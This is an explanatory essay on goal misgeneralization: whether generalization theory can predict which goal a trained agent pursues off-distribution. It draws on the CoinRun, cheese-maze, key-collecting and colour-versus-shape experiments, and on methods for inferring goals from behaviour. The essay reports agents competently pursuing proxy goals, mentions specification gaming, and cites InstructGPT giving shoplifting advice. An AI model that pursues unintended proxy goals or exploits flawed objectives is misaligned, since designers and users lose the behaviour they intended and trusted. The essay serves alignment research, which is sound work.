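# Can deep learning generalization theory predict how learned goals extend off-distribution?

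## What does training data leave undecided about a learned goal?

Deep learning generalization theory tries to explain why a neural network with many layers, fitted to a limited set of examples, also does well on other examples. Most of that theory concerns new examples of the same kind as the old ones. The problem is harder when a network controls an agent, such as a robot or a program that carries out tasks, and the agent gets into a situation that training hardly covered. The agent may simply fail, or it may competently pursue a goal that its designers never intended. AI safety researchers would like to predict that goal, and theories of generalization are an obvious place to look for help.

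### Training, reward and the training distribution

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called parameters. Each setting of the parameters gives a different function from inputs, such as the pixels of a photograph, to outputs, such as the name of the animal in it. Training is the search for a good setting. The designers supply example inputs with the right outputs and choose a loss, a number that goes up as the network's outputs get worse. An algorithm, nearly always some form of gradient descent, then changes the parameters in many small steps to reduce the loss.

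Reinforcement learning can train a network on tasks that have no list of right answers. The network controls an agent in an environment, and the designers write a reward function that scores what happens at each step. The function the network computes is called a policy. It takes in what the agent observes and returns an action, or a probability for each possible action. Training raises the policy's expected return, which is the average of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. This sum includes only the rewards the agent collects, so two reward functions that agree everywhere the agent goes in training give the algorithm the same information, however much they differ elsewhere.

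The training distribution describes which inputs can appear in training and how probable each one is. An input is off-distribution if the training distribution never or almost never produces it. Developers normally check a network on a test set, which consists of examples from the same distribution that they kept out of training. A good test score is strong evidence of how the network will perform on further inputs from that distribution, but much weaker evidence of how it will perform on other inputs.

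### The mouse and the cheese

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) gives a simple example. A mouse in a maze earns reward when it reaches a piece of cheese. The walls change from one maze to the next, so the mouse has to learn to find its way, but the cheese is always in the top-left corner. After enough training, the mouse runs straight to the cheese in mazes it hasn't seen before.

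Has it learned to go to the cheese or to go to the corner? In every training maze the two goals call for the same path and earn the same reward. Nothing in the data favours either. Then someone moves the cheese to the middle of the maze, and for the first time the mouse's route depends on the answer. (There are more than two candidates, of course. "Go to the corner unless the cheese is close by" fits the data just as well.)

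The designers want the trained system to go to the cheese, so that is the intended goal here. "Go to the corner" is a proxy goal, which earns the same or nearly the same reward in training but rewards different behavior elsewhere. Abdel Sadek and colleagues treat both goals as reward functions and sort mazes by whether they distinguish the two. A maze is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the intended one. The definition doesn't require the reverse, because it is meant to capture whether a maze ever penalizes the proxy. A maze with cheese in the corner never does, so adding more such mazes to the training data doesn't help rule out the proxy.

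Including a few mazes where the cheese isn't in the corner may not help much either. Suppose there is one such maze in 10,000, and the return from any maze is between 0 and 1. A policy that always goes to the corner then loses at most 0.0001 of average return. Real training stops short of the best possible score, and it could easily stop with a shortfall that size. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If the share of mazes that distinguish the goal from the proxy is no bigger than the shortfall that training tolerates, some policy within that tolerance will pursue the proxy in deployment.

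### Competence in the wrong direction

Goal misgeneralization occurs when a trained system stays competent off-distribution but acts as if pursuing a proxy goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gave the first demonstrations, in video-game environments that included a maze much like this one. The paper distinguishes goal misgeneralization from capability failure. A mouse that bumps into walls once the cheese has moved shows a capability failure, while one that finds its way through an unfamiliar maze to an empty corner is still competent.

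In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) produced both failures in a single agent. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order it did not know at the start. During training it shared the environment with an expert bot that visited them in the right order, and it learned to follow the bot. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that always took the wrong order, the agent followed that bot skilfully around the obstacles and accumulated negative reward, even though it could observe the reward. It would have scored about zero by standing still, so its competence made the result worse.

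The reward function in that experiment was correct throughout, which distinguishes goal misgeneralization from specification gaming, where a system exploits a mistake in what the designers asked for. Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), describes the specification as flawed in specification gaming but incomplete in goal misgeneralization, because several goals agree with it on the training data and diverge on new data.

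A better model of the world, the usual remedy for poor generalization, can make an agent's behavior worse when its learned goal is wrong. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes an agent that plans with two learned parts, one that predicts what each action will lead to and one that scores the predicted outcomes. If the scores are systematically off, improving the predictions only makes the agent more effective at reaching the wrong outcomes.

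This problem can arise even if the mouse doesn't want anything. Shah and colleagues call behaviour consistent with a goal if an observer can view it as performing some task well, even if the network does not represent the goal internally. Stricter definitions of goal-directed behaviour exist, but this one is enough to state the problem.

### Underspecification

The mouse is one example of a more general problem called underspecification, in which solutions that behave differently off-distribution fit the training data equally well. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) first shows this in a textbook epidemic model with two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the average time D for which a person stays infectious. In the early weeks infections grow at a rate of about β − 1/D, and the data determine only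 that difference. A disease with β = 0.5 and D = 4 days has the same early curve as one with β = 0.35 and D = 10 days, but an early case infects an average of 2 other people with the first disease and 3.5 with the second. D'Amour and colleagues found pairs of values that fitted the early data identically but gave forecasts of the peak that were orders of magnitude apart. The fitting procedure arrived at different pairs depending on its starting value of D.

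Neural networks have millions of unknowns instead of two. The same researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs. The copies differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training, such as the starting values of the parameters. On the ordinary test set, their average accuracy was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. The spread depended on the kind of damage (for changes in brightness it was only 0.3 points), and a copy's ordinary test score did not reliably predict its accuracy on damaged photographs. If all 50 copies had learned the same wrong lesson from the training photographs, they should have failed in the same way.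 Their accuracy varied instead, so the training procedure had not determined how a copy would handle the damage.

Using a larger model does not always remove this variation. In the same study, a larger classifier with far more pretraining still varied from seed to seed on corrupted images. Results for language models are more mixed. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) measured how much models' predictions differ when only the seed changes. The predictions of larger models became more similar again late in training, while those of smaller models never did.

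Agreement between seeds does not show, however, that the training data determined the goal. Langosco and colleagues report that their agents learned the wrong goal consistently across seeds. If fifty mouse agents all run to the empty corner, the data still did not determine that behavior. When repeated runs learn different goals, a theory could at most give the probability of each. If the runs agree on something the data left open, the training method must have a systematic preference, which a theory would have to describe.

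### Inductive bias

Inductive bias is whatever makes a learning method favour some of the functions that fit its data over others. The idea goes back to the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, who in 1980 defined bias as any basis for choosing between generalizations other than consistency with the training examples. The survey *Deep Learning in Astrophysics* (2025) quotes this definition and says Mitchell proved that a learner without any bias can do no better than memorize.

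Suppose a function must answer yes or no for every combination of ten yes-or-no features, which makes 1,024 possible inputs. If the training data cover 1,000 of them without error, the remaining 24 can take any combination of answers, so about 16.8 million functions fit the data perfectly. For any unseen input, exactly half of those functions output yes, so the data alone give no reason to prefer either answer. According to the no-free-lunch theorem, which *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition* (2020) summarizes, no set of preferences among functions is best for every problem, and any learning algorithm does better on some distributions and worse on others.

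In deep learning, the inductive bias comes from the network's architecture, the optimizer, the starting parameters and, when training has several stages, the effects of earlier stages. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) uses an idealized calculation to show how one of these can favor one policy over another that earns the same reward. The model is a weighted mixture of fixed policies, and reinforcement learning adjusts only the weights. The weights of policies that earn less than the maximum reward fall toward zero. If policies i and j both earn the maximum r\*, the logarithm of the ratio of their weights changes at the rate (wᵢ − wⱼ)(r\* − r̄), where r̄ is the average reward of the whole mixture.

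For example, a mouse might start out as 40% corner-seeker, 30% cheese-seeker and 30% aimless wanderer. As long as some of the wanderer is left, r̄ is below r\*, and the corner-seeker's lead over the cheese-seeker keeps growing, although the two earn identical rewards. Someone who knew the starting weights could have predicted this. Real networks do not come with a list of policies and their weights, which is a good part of why the general problem is hard.

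### The question for theory

For a given training distribution, architecture, optimizer and other training choices, many functions fit the data about equally well. The question is whether theory can predict, before the network is trained, which of them training will select and with what probability. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, pose nearly the same problem for agents in mazes. Their agents trained with a single goal object and then had to choose between two, a choice the training objective had not constrained. Brown and Young ask whether an agent's training history is enough to predict which object it will pick.

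It is easy to test what the mouse learned to pursue by moving the cheese and watching where the mouse goes, but someone has to think of that test. For a system that acts in the open world, there is no complete list of what might change, so it matters whether we can predict the learned goal before testing it.

Some theorems establish that training can produce an agent with the wrong goal, but not how likely this is. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, call a training environment ambiguous between two goals if both have the same optimal policies under every training distribution. They prove that training in such an environment may yield an agent that pursues the wrong goal elsewhere. The proof assumes that training may return any agent that performs optimally on the training distributions, with no preference among them, whereas actual training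 has an inductive bias toward some of these agents. The theorem of Abdel Sadek and colleagues on rare exceptions also leaves out inductive bias, as they point out.

There is little dispute that the odds of a network learning one goal rather than another depend on its inductive bias. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* says that "Inductive biases determine which of these goals generalize", and Shah and colleagues would add only random effects such as the starting parameters. Researchers disagree about what the bias of deep networks is, and whether anyone can work it out well enough to make a forecast. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) compares AI development to industrial chemistry, except that engineers can predict the loss that a given amount of data and computing power will reach but not the properties of the resulting model. Barzdukas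 and colleagues describe the science of generalization for the most advanced systems as "still in its infancy".

### What the designers meant

No theory of learning can determine which goal the designers had in mind. Suppose two laboratories run the same code on the same mazes and produce identical trained mice. One laboratory wants a mouse that fetches cheese. The other wants a mouse that waits in the corner, and puts cheese there only as bait. If the mice still go to the corner after the cheese is moved, the result is goal misgeneralization for the first laboratory but success for the second.

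Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It usually chose the gem, which they count as misgeneralization only if the designers meant it to collect lines. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues likewise set aside the question of whose purposes should guide a machine. A theory of learning could at best predict that the mouse will run to the corner. Whether that is a fault depends on what the designers intended, and they may not have decided what they wanted in a maze they never imagined.

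## What happened when agents were trained on data that fitted two goals?

The best evidence on goal misgeneralization comes from small video games, where training an agent takes little compute. A theory of learned goals has to explain the results of these experiments, including a few that surprised the researchers.

Langosco and colleagues built their main experiments from Procgen, a collection of arcade-style games in which a program generates the levels. Their agents received only the screen's pixels as input and trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, too many for an agent to succeed by memorizing routes. The researchers trained them with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard method that makes actions more likely when they turn out better than expected.

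### Coins and corners

In the game CoinRun, an agent is rewarded for reaching a coin. During training, Langosco and colleagues always put the coin at the far right of the level, next to a wall. When they later put coins in random places, the agent generally ran past them to the end of the level. It wasn't aiming for the wall either, because when the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent went through it and kept moving right all 114 times it got there. It did this even though the part of the network that estimates future reward gave its highest estimate for the spot just before the wall.

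The result is easy to reproduce. Shah and colleagues got it with a different training algorithm and ten random seeds, and their agent earned almost exactly the same reward when they made the coin invisible. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, tested a standard agent on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. It got the coin in 59.13% of them, compared with 55.50% for a simple program that only moves right and jumps at random. They think the trained agent's small lead may come from dodging monsters. They were promoting their own proprietary method, but this comparison doesn't depend on it. Trinh and Nguyen (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, examined the internals of CoinRun agents and found signs that the network did not represent the coin at all.

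There is some disagreement about whether the agent ignores the coin entirely. Langosco and colleagues found that their agent missed the coin less often than a policy that could not see it would have. Either way, the agent's tendency to move right explains nearly all of its behavior.

The same thing happened in Langosco and colleagues' version of the cheese maze, with the upper right corner as the proxy.

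### How much contrary evidence it takes

Langosco and colleagues next mixed levels with randomly placed coins into the CoinRun training data. When these made up just 2% of the levels, the agent went for the coin much more reliably, and larger shares helped further. An agent that ignores coins still bumps into most of them by accident. Based on Armstrong and colleagues' figures, it would miss about 41% of the coins in those levels, and so lose only about 0.8% of the total reward. Shah and colleagues found that agents trained with coins placed anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level went on to collect coins everywhere.

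The corner of a maze is a much harder proxy to train away. Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner, and enlarged that region in steps from size 1 to size 16. The agents got better at finding cheese elsewhere as the region grew, but they kept relying on location until the region was quite large. Langosco and colleagues call this somewhat surprising, but it may be less so if the agents had learned a blend of the two goals, such as heading for the corner and looking for cheese on arrival, because no training level would have penalized that.

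Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that Langosco and colleagues tried no share of disambiguating levels between zero and 2%. Abdel Sadek's team varied the share from 0.001% to 10% in their own grid-based mazes, using ordinary training as a baseline for minimax-regret training, which seeks out levels where the agent falls furthest short. Under ordinary training, the mouse kept going to the corner until around 10% of the levels had the cheese elsewhere. In another game, the cheese normally sat on a dish, and the proxy goal was to go to the dish. There, about 1% of disambiguating levels was enough to stop the mouse from following the proxy. One possible reason is that the dish moves from maze to maze, so the mouse has to learn to locate an object under either goal, whereas the corner never moves.

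The change from one goal to the other was gradual. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested one trained mouse from each condition in a single maze, with the cheese in 122 different positions. Mice that had seen more disambiguating levels found the cheese in more of the positions, but some still failed to find it in certain positions. Describing such a mouse as pursuing either "the cheese" or "the corner" is a simplification.

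These results are hard to reconcile with any account in which an agent drops a proxy once following it loses enough reward. With 1% of disambiguating levels, a mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 1% of its return, about the same as the coin-ignoring agent lost in CoinRun. Yet the CoinRun agents mostly changed their goal and the mice did not. The comparison is rough, since the CoinRun agents saw pixels and the mice saw a grid of yes-or-no values. Still, the reward at stake evidently doesn't determine on its own whether an agent changes its goal, and a theory would have to predict a different threshold for each pair of goals.

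### When the means become the goal

In some games, agents kept pursuing something that had only been useful as a step towards reward. Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for opening chests, each of which used up one key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent made detours to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to collect the pictures of keys in its inventory, which was displayed at the top of the screen.

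Shah and colleagues found something similar with shields. Their agent earned a point for each apple and lost one whenever a monster caught it. It could also pick up shields, which earned no points but destroyed monsters on contact. One group of agents trained on games of 25 steps, in which there is almost always a monster about and a shield is almost always worth having. In games of 200 steps, these agents had often destroyed all the monsters early on, but they kept collecting shields when they could have been collecting apples. Their behaviour fell between that of a pure shield collector and that of agents trained on the long games. Training on games of 100 steps removed the problem almost entirely.

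An agent can also create the unfamiliar situation itself. In another game from Shah and colleagues, an agent learned continuously, with no separate test phase, and earned reward by chopping down trees, which grew back faster when more of them were standing. At first the agent chopped so slowly that speeding up always helped, so learning to "chop sustainably" and learning to "chop as fast as possible" involved the same changes. As it got better at chopping, it cut down nearly all the trees and earned almost no reward for a long time before it learned to chop sustainably. When the researchers changed the rules so that a cleared forest could never regrow, the agent still cleared it.

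One of their cases involves no reinforcement learning. They gave the language model Gopher ten worked examples in which a computer asks for the values of two unknown letters and then evaluates an expression such as x + y − 3. Given an expression with one or three unknowns, Gopher asked the right number of questions. Given 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" before giving the answer. The prompt described the task correctly, but the examples fitted the rule "ask at least one question first" as well as the intended rule. Gopher's parameters did not change, so a theory about how gradient descent selects parameters would at best explain this behavior indirectly.

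Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they designed many of these cases to produce goal misgeneralization, so the cases are weak evidence of how often it happens when nobody is trying to cause it. The agent that followed an "anti-expert" was an exception, because it turned up in an existing project. Another possible case from outside the laboratory is InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI had trained to be helpful, truthful and harmless. It gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store, perhaps because it had learned to be informative whether or not the answer was harmful. But the people who rated its answers during training had instructions to put helpfulness first, so the training may have rewarded such advice.

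### Yellow gem or red line

In their last maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues had an agent trained on a yellow line choose between a yellow gem and a red line. Neither position nor usefulness played a part. Excluding cases where the red line blocked the way to the gem, the agent chose the gem 89% of the time (n = 102). This suggests that colour matters more to these networks than shape.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found another explanation for part of this result. The game shrinks each image from 512 × 512 pixels to 64 × 64 before the agent receives it. In their sample of levels, this erased the line about half the time and the gem about 20% of the time. An agent with no preference, which goes to the only object it can see and picks at random when it sees both or neither, would end up at the gem in about 65%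 of trials. The original 89% still suggests a preference, but much less strongly than it seemed to.

They then built a simpler version with small mazes, pure colours and objects that stay visible. A training run took 40 minutes of computing instead of 40 hours, so they could train over 1,000 agents and test them in more than 10 million games. The first 100 agents all learned to reach a yellow line. They differed only in the random seed, which here also determined the training levels. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, most strongly preferred the gem, as Langosco and colleagues had found.

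Then Ramanauskas and Şimşek replaced the red line with a green one. Many of the same agents now chose the line, while others still chose the gem. A general preference for colour over shape can't explain this change, since neither line is yellow.

They propose an explanation based on how computers store images. The agent receives three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Pure yellow is full red plus full green, with no blue, so an agent can find a yellow line by using either the red grid or the green grid. Both methods work perfectly in training. If the agent uses the green grid, it can't detect a red line on a black background, so it detects only the yellow gem and goes to it. It can detect a green line as well as the gem, so in that test it can go to the object with the familiar shape. For an agent that uses the red grid, the results of the two tests are reversed. The apparent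 preference for colour therefore came largely from which objects the agent could detect.

The original textures contained more of some colours than others, so the researchers trained another 100 agents on black backgrounds. The tests with red and green lines now gave similar results. When the agents had to choose between a red line and a green line, they split about evenly, and many had no strong preference. An agent's choice in that test also helped to predict whether it would take the yellow gem over the red line, accounting for a little over half of the variation between agents (R² = 0.56).

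That leaves much of the agents' behavior unexplained. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so it seems to have learned something about shape as well. Ramanauskas and Şimşek also trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background, where only one channel shows the object, and expected the effect to disappear. But when offered a yellow line and a red gem, the agents split roughly evenly between the two. Ramanauskas and Şimşek write that they do not know how to explain this.

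### One training recipe, many agents

Langosco and colleagues had reported the same behaviour from every seed, and the test with the red line mostly supports this. But only the test with a green line showed that those 100 agents were not all alike. Agreement between seeds on one test is therefore weak evidence that the runs learned the same goal. A theory that predicted only the majority behaviour would have passed the red-line test and failed the green-line test.

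Some differences are much rarer. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which appears in all three colour channels, and gave each agent 11 choices between two objects, with 1,000 levels per choice. Only one agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. Another did worse than random movement whenever both lines were pure red, green or blue. A strong preference over 1,000 levels is not a fluke of measurement, though a search through 512 agents for anything odd will find something, and the researchers dismiss one of their own oddities as a statistical artefact.

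An outlier that occurs in about 1 in 500 training runs is very hard to find by retraining. Ten runs would have about a 2% chance of including one, and a hundred runs about 18%. Developers of the largest AI models cannot afford even ten runs. To be useful for such a model, a theory would have to predict how likely the unusual outcomes are, as well as which outcome is usual.

### Simplicity and density

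Langosco and colleagues suggest that agents may learn a proxy because it is easier to learn than the intended goal. The proxy may depend on features that are simpler or that otherwise suit the network's inductive bias. Or it may be denser, meaning that an agent rewarded for the proxy would receive reward more often.

Both ideas are plausible, but the experiments do not test them. Langosco and colleagues did not measure the simplicity of a proxy, and they never varied it while holding the proxy's density fixed, or the reverse. In CoinRun the two possible causes occur together, because moving right doesn't require the network to recognize a coin, and a reward for moving right would be given at almost every step.

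Density can't fully explain the maze results, because in training the mouse reaches the corner and the cheese at the same moment, so neither goal is rewarded earlier or more often. The same is true of the yellow line's colour and shape. Density does fit keys and chests, where the agent always picks up a key before it opens a chest, and Langosco and colleagues offer it there as one possible reason. They cite earlier work in which agents earned more of the true reward when trained on a proxy, but those agents were rewarded for the proxy, whereas this agent was never rewarded for keys. Density would therefore have to act indirectly, perhaps through the network's estimates of future reward, which should rise when the agent picks up a key. A more mundane explanation is that keys were scarce in training, so every key was worth collecting and the agent had no occasion to learn when to stop.

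Simplicity is harder to rule out, mainly because it is easy to invoke after the fact. Someone who had seen only the yellow gem result could say that colour is simpler than shape because it is directly in the pixels. But the red channel is no simpler than the green one, and which one the agent followed depended on the random seed, so someone relying on simplicity could at most have predicted an even split. A forecaster would also have had to consider the numbers the network receives, in which yellow is two signals, red and green, rather than what a person sees on the screen. There is evidence that agents start with simple policies. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) observed an agent move in stages to more complex policies that earn more reward. But that does not establish which of two goals is simpler.

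### Forecasting a choice from the training history

In the largest set of cases so far, shape generally guided agents' choices more than colour, the reverse of the the earlier result. Brown and Young trained 298 agents to reach objects such as a red cross or a blue diamond, some with one goal and some with two in succession, and then offered each agent 276 different pairs of objects. The agents' preferences depended on the particular features. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red things, while one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red things and only weakly preferred diamonds. Black had the least influence of any feature, perhaps because the maze walls were also black.

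Agents also kept preferences from earlier goals. An agent trained first on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still sought out blue things and diamonds. If the two goals shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more and learned much less about whatever was new in the second goal. Reversing the order of two such goals could change the final preferences considerably.

Brown and Young went on to predict these choices from the training history. Their model gives each colour and shape a value and adds the two to get the value of an object. Training on an object raises its total value to a fixed level. How the increase is shared out depends on a table M, which records how strongly training on one feature affects the value of another. For an agent that starts from zero and trains on a red cross, the share that goes to the shape is

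(M[cross, cross] + M[red, cross]) / (M[red, red] + M[cross, cross] + 2M[red, cross]).

With Brown and Young's fitted numbers, this is (8.88 − 0.41) / (4.52 + 8.88 − 0.83), or about 67%. The same calculation for a red diamond gives the shape 44%, so the model reproduces the difference between the two agents above.

Across all the agents, the model correctly predicted which object the agent preferred in 87.7% of the pairs that were not close to a tie. A version that used only the most recent training goal was correct in 77.3%. When Brown and Young fitted the model only to agents with a single goal, it still predicted the choices of agents with two goals much better than chance.

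The result is impressive for a model with 57 adjustable numbers, given that each agent's network has 4.8 million parameters. But Brown and Young trained each agent with only one seed, so they can't say how much of the remaining error is due to chance. They also used only one network design and one kind of maze. More importantly, the 57 numbers came from observing trained agents' choices, and the model doesn't explain why a cross should count for more than a diamond. To forecast the goal of an agent unlike any earlier one, someone would have to work that out from the network and the pixels.

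## Does predicting what a network does tell us its goal?

Brown and Young predicted which of two objects an agent would walk to. This is a prediction about the agent's behavior, though it can easily be read as one about its goal. Theories of generalization describe the function that a network computes. For the mouse in the maze, that function is in effect a very long list that gives an action for every picture of a maze. "Go to the corner" is not on the list. It is a short description that an observer comes up with to explain the actions, and a different description may explain them equally well.

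### Agents and devices

Goal misgeneralization requires an agent that still acts competently, so Langosco and colleagues needed a way to tell when we are justified in describing a system as having goals. They adapted one from *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018). It builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we may credit a system with beliefs and desires when doing so helps us predict it. This doesn't help with a falling stone, because if we say it "wants to reach the ground" we still have to explain why its path is a parabola, and Newton's laws are simpler. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "turn on the heating below 20 degrees" and "keep the room near 20 degrees" are about equally simple. The goal description is far simpler for the policy network of the Go program AlphaGo, which plays well even without searching ahead. "It wants to win at Go" takes one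 line, while a mechanical description would need a huge list of weights.

Orseau and colleagues turn this into a comparison of probabilities. They describe a device directly, by how it responds to its inputs, and an agent by the reward function it tries to maximize. For a trajectory τ, which is a record of what the system observed and did, they compute two weighted averages:

p_agt(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R), summed over candidate reward functions R

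p_dev(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) η(d), summed over candidate devices d

Here η is the weight each candidate has before anyone sees the trajectory, and p(τ | R) is the probability of trajectory τ for an agent that usually takes the best action for R but sometimes makes a random mistake. If agents and devices are equally likely beforehand, the probability that the system is an agent is p_agt / (p_agt + p_dev). If it is an agent, the probability of each reward function is proportional to p(τ | R) η(R). According to Langosco and colleagues, a policy shows goal misgeneralization if it earns little reward in a new environment while p_agt exceeds p_dev on average over its trajectories there.

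The table is a worked example with three trajectories of the mouse and made-up likelihoods. The only candidate goals are seeking the cheese and seeking the corner, which start with equal weight.

| What the mouse does | Likelihood if it seeks cheese | Likelihood if it seeks the corner | Agent average | Device average | Probability of an agent | If an agent, probability of "corner" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
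| Cheese in the corner: runs straight there | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 99% | 50% |
| Cheese in the middle: runs to the empty corner | 0.0001 | 0.1 | 0.05005 | 0.001 | 98% | 99.9% |
| Cheese in the middle: runs in circles | 0.00001 | 0.00001 | 0.00001 | 0.01 | 0.1% | 50% |

In the training maze, the mouse is almost certainly an agent, but its behavior doesn't show which goal it has. The other two mice both miss the cheese. Running to the corner counts as goal misgeneralization, while running in circles counts as a capability failure.

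If the researcher had not thought of the corner and had listed only the cheese, the agent average for the second trajectory would drop to 0.0001, and the probability of an agent would fall from 98% to 9%. A mouse that runs skillfully to the corner would then count as a capability failure.

Langosco and colleagues avoided this in their check by including every accessible square of a 20 × 20 grid among the possible goals. A policy that always went to the old goal position had an average −log p of 14.1 under the agent hypothesis and 30 under the device hypothesis, which favors the agent hypothesis by a factor of about 8 million. A policy that wandered until it hit a memorized path had only a 7% probability of being an agent. But they wrote these trajectories themselves to imitate each kind of behavior, so the check shows only that the definition sorts clear cases correctly. They did not apply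 it to their CoinRun or maze networks. They acknowledge that choosing sensible weights for the candidate goals is hard, and that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in complex environments.

Armstrong and colleagues use a simpler definition that doesn't mention devices. An agent misgeneralizes if its policy roughly maximizes some other reward function in both the old and new environments, but maximizes the true reward function only in the old ones. As written, this is too easy to satisfy, because any policy perfectly maximizes a reward function that assigns 1 to whatever the policy does and 0 to everything else.

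### Many rewards for one policy

That trick exploits a well-known problem in inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer a reward function from behavior. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) reports that Ng and Russell, who first stated the task formally in 2000, already acknowledged that many reward functions can explain one policy. They worked out which ones do so when the policy is optimal and the reward depends only on the current state. A reward of zero everywhere is always among them, since every policy is optimal for it.

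Some of this ambiguity is harmless. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) catalogues the changes to a reward function that leave various kinds of data the same. One of them, potential shaping, assigns any number Φ(s) to each state and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9, and Φ is 1 in one corridor square and 0 elsewhere. The mouse then earns an extra 0.9 for entering the square and loses 1 for leaving it a step later. Discounting multiplies the later loss by 0.9, so the two cancel. The added reward therefore gives the mouse no reason to change its route in this maze or any other.

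Other changes are harmless only while the environment stays the same. If a door in the maze is locked, we can't tell from the mouse's behavior what reward it would get for going through, so that reward could be any number. The number matters once the door is unlocked. In general, Skalse and colleagues group together all the reward functions that would produce the same data. The ambiguity is harmless for a given purpose if every reward function in a group leads to the same answer for that purpose. If all the data come from the training mazes, "cheese" and "corner" are in the same group, and the ambiguity is harmless only while the cheese stays in the corner.

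Data from different environments help identify an agent's goal. If an agent always acts optimally, its behavior across all possible environments would in principle determine its reward function, apart from harmless differences such as scale. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop the assumption of optimality in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They split a policy into a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into actions and includes any biases and mistakes. Any reward function is then compatible with any policy, because some planner would produce that policy from that reward function.

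Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest pair, measured by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, favors useless answers. One has a planner that ignores the reward function and outputs the observed policy. Another is the trick above, a reward for whatever the policy does, with a planner that picks the action with the largest immediate reward. Specifying either pair takes a program barely longer than one for the policy alone, and no pair can be much simpler than the policy it produces. Favoring simplicity also doesn't distinguish a reward function from its opposite. A mouse that loves cheese and plans well behaves exactly like one that hates cheese and always picks the worst available action, and the two descriptions are about equally long.

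These results hold for any programming language in which a few basic operations, such as flipping a sign, are short. The paper also conjectures, from informal arguments about human biases, that the answer people would consider sensible is much more complex than the useless ones. This conjecture might not hold for a small network in a maze.

Still, the problem affects the basic distinction between goal misgeneralization and capability failure. A mouse that runs to the empty corner may have the corner as its goal and plan well, which would be goal misgeneralization. Or it may have the cheese as its goal but always plan as if the cheese were in the corner, which would be a capability failure. Both mice would take the same path in every possible maze. The test used by Langosco and colleagues favors the corner as the goal because it assumes that the mouse knows the maze and makes only random mistakes.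 This is reasonable, but it is what Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption, which observations of behavior alone cannot justify.

### A measure of goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the choice between agent and device with a matter of degree. They ask how much better one can predict a system's decisions by assuming that it pursues a certain utility function, which plays the same role as a reward function, than by guessing at random. They don't assume that the system is good at it. For each level of expected utility that an agent could reach, they take the most random policy that reaches it, and then see which of these policies best predicts the system. The score is called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG:

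MEG = max over π′ of E[Σ (log π′(D) − log(1/n))]

Here π′ ranges over the most-random policies, the sum is over the decisions D, each of which has n options, and the average is over the system's actual behavior.

In their example, a mouse has cheese on its left or right and moves towards it 80% of the time. The best-fitting policy also does so 80% of the time and has a predictive score of 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing scores ln 0.5 = −0.69, so the mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always moves towards the cheese and a mouse that always runs away from it both have an MEG of 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options.

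To compute the score, someone has to supply a utility function, a family of them, or a list of variables that the goal might concern. They must also run other policies in the environment, so recordings of the system are not enough. The choice of variables can determine the score. If the variables are the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, so MacDermott and colleagues see little point in measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes. If the list omits the variable that matters, as with the missing corner above, the score can be misleadingly low.

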